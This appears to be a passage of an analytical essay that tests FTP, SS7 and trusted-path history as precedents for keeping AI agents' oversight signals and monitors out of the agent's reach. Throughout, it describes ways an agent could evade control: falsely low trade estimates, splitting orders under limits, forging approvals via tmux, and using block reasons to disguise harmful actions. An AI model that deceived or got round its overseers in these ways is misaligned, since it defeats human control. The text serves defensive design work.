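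Both remedies suggest that developers can partly repair this channel. But ordinary training can also degrade it unintentionally, so test results showing how well a monitor reads a model's reasoning may no longer hold after the model's next round of training.

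## Whether FTP is a good precedent, premise by premise

Several authors have compared AI systems with older ways of carrying signals, but none appears to have used FTP as a precedent. The essay on Schneier on Security compared them with the telephone network, as did CERT.at in December 2025. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, rejects a comparison with databases.

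Those three comparisons concern hostile text that reaches a model, while others concern how to control an agent from outside. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes separate channels for agents' traffic and cites payment companies that isolate the systems holding card data. This would separate agents from other users of a service, not an agent from its overseer. Akidau, Rockwood and colleagues at the software company Redpanda come closer to an oversight channel in *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents* (2026). They want access rules, limits and audit records to travel on channels that an agent can neither read nor write. The nearest precedent they name is the service mesh, in which a small proxy beside each program enforces rules and records traffic.

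The argument from FTP therefore has to be reconstructed. In its simplest form, it runs:

1. FTP separated control from data.
2. Its security failures arose where the two were entangled.
3. An oversight channel stands to an agent's output as control stands to data in FTP.
4. So oversight signals should travel where the agent cannot write.

The argument also needs an unstated assumption, that FTP was safe wherever control and data stayed apart.

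### FTP separated control from data

This is true, but FTP's designers split the connections mainly so that a cancel command could get past a file in transit, not for security. *FTP RIP* (Eckert, 2020) quotes a 2020 message in which Day repeated this reason. Reed added that two connections were simpler than inventing an out-of-band feature inside TCP, which would have complicated congestion handling.

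A design can serve a purpose its makers never considered, but the evidence for that has to come from how the design performed. FTP's early history provides little such evidence. The single-connection versions of 1971 disappeared long before anyone seriously attacked FTP, so nobody can compare how the single-connection and two-connection designs fared against the same attackers.

The designers' reason supports a separate channel for one oversight signal, the stop order, which can get stuck in an agent's conversation just as a cancel command could get stuck behind a file. A separate route to the harness lets the order arrive in time. This benefit is distinct from preventing the agent from forging an order, and it applies even if the agent is honest.

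### Its security failures arose where control and data were entangled

The bounce attack, the Java applets and the attack on FireWall-1 all used the control connection, which was already separate from the connection that carries files. The client had to be allowed to write to the control connection because users request files through it. Separating the two connections further would therefore not have stopped any of these attacks.

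The attacks worked because a server or firewall took an address or port from text the client had written and acted on it. The remedies either got the address or port from a different source or restricted its allowed values. CERT/CC thought it safest to prevent a server from connecting to arbitrary machines, which does not change how separate the control and data connections are.

Hobbit's export example fits the premise best, because a file left one server as data and arrived at another as commands. But the restricted server accepted the commands because they came from an American university's address. In the notation of Lampson and colleagues, the university's server was quoting the user in France, and the restricted server treated the quoted commands as the university's own.

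Stolen data connections are evidence against the premise. Attackers could steal them because FTP tied the data connection too loosely to the control connection, and TLS session reuse helped by tying the two more tightly. A designer who learned from FTP only that control and data should be more separate would make this problem worse.

The record instead supports the premise that FTP failed when a device relied on a value from someone who could gain by falsifying it, and when a message on one connection did not reliably identify the event on the other. Neither fault depends on the number of connections.

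### An oversight channel stands to an agent's output as control stands to data

To test this premise, it helps to pair each part of an FTP session with its closest counterpart in an agent:

| FTP | Agent | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Agent | A client program follows its user's commands; an agent decides for itself how to carry out a task |
| Control connection | Path that carries tool calls to the harness | Tool outputs usually return to the agent by the same path, while FTP sends files separately |
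| Data connection | Files and network traffic that result from a tool call | Many of these effects never pass through the harness |
| Server | Harness and the tools it runs | The overseer usually controls the harness; an FTP server may belong to a stranger |
| Firewall with an FTP gateway | Monitor that can block actions | The firewall reads traffic meant for the server; the harness gives the monitor its input |
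| Firewall's table of permitted connections | Verdicts and approvals | A table entry names an address and port; an approval may cover a vaguely worded task |
| Administrator's rules and the firewall's log | Policies, stop orders and records | The weakest match is the stop order, which may have to halt programs already running |

The control connection corresponds to the path for tool calls, and an agent has to write to that path to do any work. Oversight signals correspond to the items in the last two rows, which are not part of FTP. Administrators and firewall makers added them later.

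The premise should therefore compare an agent's tool calls with PORT commands, and a monitor's verdicts on those calls with a firewall's table of permitted connections. This correction makes FTP more relevant, because the attackers shaped the firewall's table without write access to it, and an agent could influence a monitor's verdict in the same way.

Other authors also put the monitor in the firewall's place. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) does so because every message crosses a trust boundary. Outgoing messages may expose the user's data, and incoming ones may manipulate the agent. In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) give a fuller argument based on the end-to-end principle of network design, which says that a function belongs at the endpoints when only they can perform it correctly and completely. Because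 hostile text can manipulate an agent, the agent cannot be relied on to block its own leaks, so Tran and colleagues place the check outside it, in a program called a sidecar. The sidecar intercepts each agent's requests, messages and outside calls, and can allow, redact or deny them, or ask the user. It gets its policies from a system the agents cannot reach.

A monitor outside the agent, like a firewall, can enforce a decision even if the agent ignores it, which is a good reason to put it there. But it also has a firewall's weakness, because it judges text that another program will interpret. FireWall-1 and the FTP client parsed the same packets as different messages. Similarly, a monitor that reads `make clean` may misjudge what the command does in that project's Makefile.

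But some mistakes do more harm than others. A firewall normally blocked incoming connections, so when its FTP gateway accepted a false command, it created an opening for an attack that would otherwise have failed. A monitor whose approval replaces a person's creates the same risk. Deceiving a monitor that only searches stored records and raises alarms does not let the agent do anything it could not have done without a monitor, unless people have become less careful because they rely on the alarms.

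The firewall also stood between a protected network and strangers, and it generally treated commands from inside as safe. An agent works on the inside, with its user's files and passwords. The applet attack is the closest FTP parallel, since the applet ran on a protected computer and sent its commands from there.

A check that runs outside the agent may still depend on the agent for its facts. Tran and colleagues suggest a function, `check_flow(sender, recipient, task, labels)`, which would run each time data moves from one party to another. A sidecar can observe the sender and recipient, but the task and the labels describing the data are harder to observe. If the agent supplies them, the function relies on reported values, much as a firewall relied on FTP's PORT command. Tran and colleagues avoid part of this problem by requiring that an agent's permissions be issued by a trusted authority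 "rather than claimed by the agent itself". They leave open how detailed permissions concerning private information should be.

### FTP's successors use one connection

The protocols that largely replaced FTP do not use separate control and data connections. Despite its name, SFTP is a separate protocol that runs over SSH, an encrypted login system. It carries commands and files over a single connection, according to the vendor guide *SFTP vs. FTPS*. HTTPS also sends requests and files over one encrypted connection. If these successors are safer without a physical split, it is unclear why an agent's overseer should want one.

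SFTP keeps commands and files apart by marking boundaries. Each message begins with its length and type, and most carry a request number that the server repeats so that its answer can be matched to the request. If a file contains text that looks like a delete command, the receiver only stores it, because the preceding length marks those bytes as part of the file. There is no second connection for a stranger to steal, and the messages contain no address for a firewall to act on.

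The objection shows that the rule for agents cannot depend on separate wires or connections, but not that an agent may write anywhere it likes. Lampson and colleagues would count the marked messages as subchannels, which remain trustworthy only if whoever writes the content cannot also write the marks. SFTP lets the client write both, which is harmless because the client is allowed to send commands anyway. In a log shared by an agent and its harness, the harness would have to write every mark.

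Websites have had serious trouble with failed boundaries between requests. In HTTP/1.1, an older version of the web's protocol that many servers still use, requests follow one another on a connection with nothing between them, and there are several ways to state a request's length. Kettle, in *HTTP/1.1 must die*, explains how attackers exploit this in request smuggling. On a large website, a front-end server often passes many visitors' requests to a back-end server over shared connections. If the two servers calculate different lengths for an attacker's request, the back-end may treat the end of it as the beginning of the next visitor's request, making the attacker's content part of another person's command. Encryption does not help, because both servers are supposed to read the traffic.

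One such fault inside Cloudflare, which relays traffic for other websites, exposed more than 24 million sites. Cloudflare fixed it within hours of a report. Kettle argues that six years of repairs to individual servers have hidden the problem without solving it. HTTP/2, the next version, gives messages a built-in length and almost eliminates these attacks if servers use it all the way to the back-end. But many front-ends accept HTTP/2 and then convert requests to HTTP/1.1, which adds another length and so another way for servers to differ on where a request ends.

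A log can go through similar conversions when one program writes it to a file, another turns it into a database entry, and a third copies it into a monitor's input. Each program has to preserve the boundary between the harness's text and the agent's.

Marked boundaries can replace a separate connection when ordinary software reads the record, but they give much weaker protection when the monitor is a language model. Software can count bytes and refuse to treat anything before the end of a message as a command, but a model has no equivalent mechanism. Ye and colleagues found that models respond to what text sounds like even when markers assign it to another role. Leaving the agent's prose out of the monitor's input, as auto mode does, is more dependable than labeling it.

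### A firewall parses commands and a monitor judges meaning

Either of two differences might make FTP's history a poor guide. An FTP gateway had to recognize a few commands in a fixed format, whereas a monitor has to decide whether a deletion is what the user wanted. The agent being monitored may also learn to get around the monitor.

Attackers adapted to firewalls even though FTP's formats were fixed. After each repair, Olsson and others found new ways to plant a false reply, and AI has since sped up this kind of search. Kettle (2026), in *Can AI do novel security research?*, describes an AI system that read 138 internet standards in fragments of one to three sentences, generated about 30,000 possible ways to confuse web servers about where requests end, and tried them on live sites whose owners allow such tests. One method worked on more than 200 websites, including an American bank's.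 Kettle had studied these attacks for four years and writes that he would never have paid much attention to the line in the standard that inspired this method.

However, an agent may have better opportunities to adapt than these attackers did, because it receives verdicts during its normal work. Auto mode even gives it the reason for a block. This feedback helps an honest agent find a safer method, but it could also help a dishonest one disguise a harmful action better.

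The difference between format and meaning is harder to answer. A programmer can correct a parser by comparing it with a written standard, but no standard defines what a user wanted. CERT.at doubts that a device at the network's edge could screen text for hostile instructions, because almost any English sentence can be an instruction to a model, and the device would itself need a language model. It suggests having a second model oversee the agent or, preferably, using ordinary software to limit what the agent can do.

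Fixed limits cannot cover everything either. Tran and colleagues point out that such limits can keep an agent from contacting an unapproved service but not from sharing too much with an approved one. For example, an agent may use both a health application and a restaurant booking service, but a patient's medical details may belong only in the health application. They would use fixed rules for clear cases and a model that considers the context for the rest.

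One problem in FTP's history concerned what a command meant. The applet's PORT command was correctly written, so no parser could tell it from one the user intended. Administrators could only limit which ports such a command opened. An agent's overseer can similarly limit the damage from a wrong judgement, but FTP's history doesn't show how to make that judgement.

FTP gives an AI monitor a reason to take facts from somewhere other than the agent's account, and the monitor's reliance on meaning strengthens that reason. To mislead a parser, an attacker had to produce text in the right format at the right place, but a model may respond to any persuasive sentence.

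### The telephone network after it separated its signals

The telephone network fits the argument's first three steps better than FTP does. Telephone companies separated signaling from voice calls to curb abuse, and the move to Signaling System 7 (SS7) stopped the callers it was meant to exclude.

SS7's later history shows the limits of that success. The new network kept callers out but accepted commands from every telephone company on it. *Bad Connection* (Miller and Lange, 2026), a report from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, explains that SS7 cannot verify who sent a command or whether anyone has changed it. More than a thousand mobile operators now exchange signals, and other companies buy or lease access. Anyone who obtains access can send commands, such as one to locate a phone, that appear to come from a legitimate operator.

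Miller and Lange traced two surveillance campaigns. One tried to locate a company executive through several 3G and 4G networks in November 2024. The other sent a text message containing hidden commands for the phone's SIM card, meant to make the phone reveal its location. The separate signaling network could not prevent that, because the phone still accepted commands inside a message. Diameter, the signaling protocol that 4G networks use, supports encryption and authentication, but operators have largely failed to turn them on.

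Attackers can also take over a legitimate sender. In November 2026, the security company Enea reported that a group called SilentAir had hijacked equipment inside mobile networks to intercept calls and text messages, mainly those of Taiwanese subscribers (Kovacs, 2026, *SilentAir Hackers Intercept Calls, SMS From Inside Mobile Networks*). The networks belonged to Asian operators (Mascellino, 2026, *Hacked Asian Telcos Used to Intercept Taiwanese Calls and Texts*).

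The blog post *SS7 Was the First Agent Trust Crisis* applies this history to agents. The comparison fits an oversight channel on which the harness, subagents, add-ons and outside tools can all post messages. Even if the main agent has no access, it may control a subagent that does, and an attacker may control one of the tools. The designer has to identify every possible sender and give each only the access it needs. For instance, a subagent might be allowed to submit its results but not a verdict on them.

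### The trusted path in secure operating systems

For approvals, the "trusted path" in operating systems is a closer precedent than FTP. A trusted path lets a user communicate directly with the system's security software. Without one, a malicious program can draw a convincing copy of the login screen and record the password that someone types into it. In 1985, the US Defense Department's criteria for secure computers required a trusted path at the higher grades. In Windows, for example, an administrator can require users to press Ctrl+Alt+Delete before logging in. The operating system handles that key combination itself, so an ordinary program with a fake login screen cannot intercept it.

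Unlike FTP's split, the trusted path was designed from the beginning to defend against untrusted software running on the same computer as the user's session. It assures the user that a question comes from the system, and it ensures that the answer the system receives comes from the user. An agent that can control the terminal through tmux could defeat these protections by displaying a false question or pressing the approval key. A company could prevent this by sending approval requests to a phone or another screen that the agent's account cannot control.

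The trusted path does not guarantee that the question describes the action correctly or that anyone reads it carefully. If the phone shows only the agent's description of a command, the administrator is still relying on the agent's report, even though the channel is secure. In Anthropic's test, the paid testers who approved most of the planted dangerous commands did so themselves, without forged keystrokes.

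### Three ways to check a trade

A trading system can test the conclusion about channels separately from the question of where values come from. Akidau and colleagues built a demonstration in which agents manage clients' investments. One agent recommends a trade, with an estimated amount and a written reason. The surrounding software compares the estimate with a limit, then either lets another agent carry out the trade or holds it for a person's approval.

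Suppose the limit is $10,000. The agent orders 500 shares at $60 each, worth $30,000, but gives an estimate of $3,000.

The software copies the agent's own estimate to an approval service over a separate connection that the agent cannot write to. The $3,000 figure arrives intact, and the service approves the trade. The check has failed, even though this setup satisfies the conclusion of the argument from FTP as it is usually understood.

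Akidau and colleagues' own design may have this weakness. They describe the estimated value as a signal the agent "neither sees nor controls", although the agent produces the estimate. They also argue that misreporting it cannot bypass approval because the check happens downstream of the agent, but checking downstream does not correct a false number. The check would work if the software calculated the value itself. It would also work if the software capped the trade at the estimate, because a low estimate would then only make the trade smaller.

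**A shared channel with observed values.** The agent's order, estimate and explanation arrive in one message. The software ignores the estimate. It takes the number of shares from the order it will send to the broker and the price from its own source, calculates $30,000, and holds the trade. An FTP server that lets PORT reach only the originating client works similarly. It reads the command from a connection that carries the client's text, but gets the client's address from the connection itself.

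Observed values can lose this advantage if the software passes them on as text. A website's front-end server often adds a line containing the visitor's address to each request it forwards to the back-end. Kettle reports that request smuggling can let an attacker forge this address, so that the back-end reads a false one even though the front-end observed the real one. Similarly, a trading system that puts its calculated value in the same message as the agent's explanation must ensure that the agent cannot imitate that field.

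**A separate channel with observed values.** The software calculates $30,000 and sends it to the approval service over a connection that the agent cannot write to. A false estimate has no effect, and neither does a forged field in the order's explanation. Akidau and colleagues handle clients' identities this way. An agent's request for a client's investments does not name the client. The software identifies the client from the agent's credentials, so the agent cannot request another client's account. EPSV made a similar change to FTP by leaving the address out of the server's reply.

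The three designs respond differently to three kinds of deception:

| Design | False estimate | Forged field in the software's format | Ten orders of 50 shares each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate channel, agent's reports | Trade goes through | No effect | Trades go through |
| Shared channel, observed values | Trade held | Works if the field's boundaries fail | Trades go through |
| Separate channel, observed values | Trade held | No effect | Trades go through |

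Replacing the agent's estimate with an observed value stops the false estimate on either kind of channel. Separating the channel adds protection against forged fields. Neither change stops the agent from splitting its purchase into ten truthfully reported orders of $3,000, each below the limit.

Akidau and colleagues hide the limit from the agent, which makes such a plan harder, but the agent could still learn roughly where the limit lies if it can find out which orders the software held. Their example of a rule that software can enforce, a limit of ten trades an hour, would also let all ten orders through. If the software instead added up the value of recent trades, it would hold the fourth order, which brings the total to $12,000.
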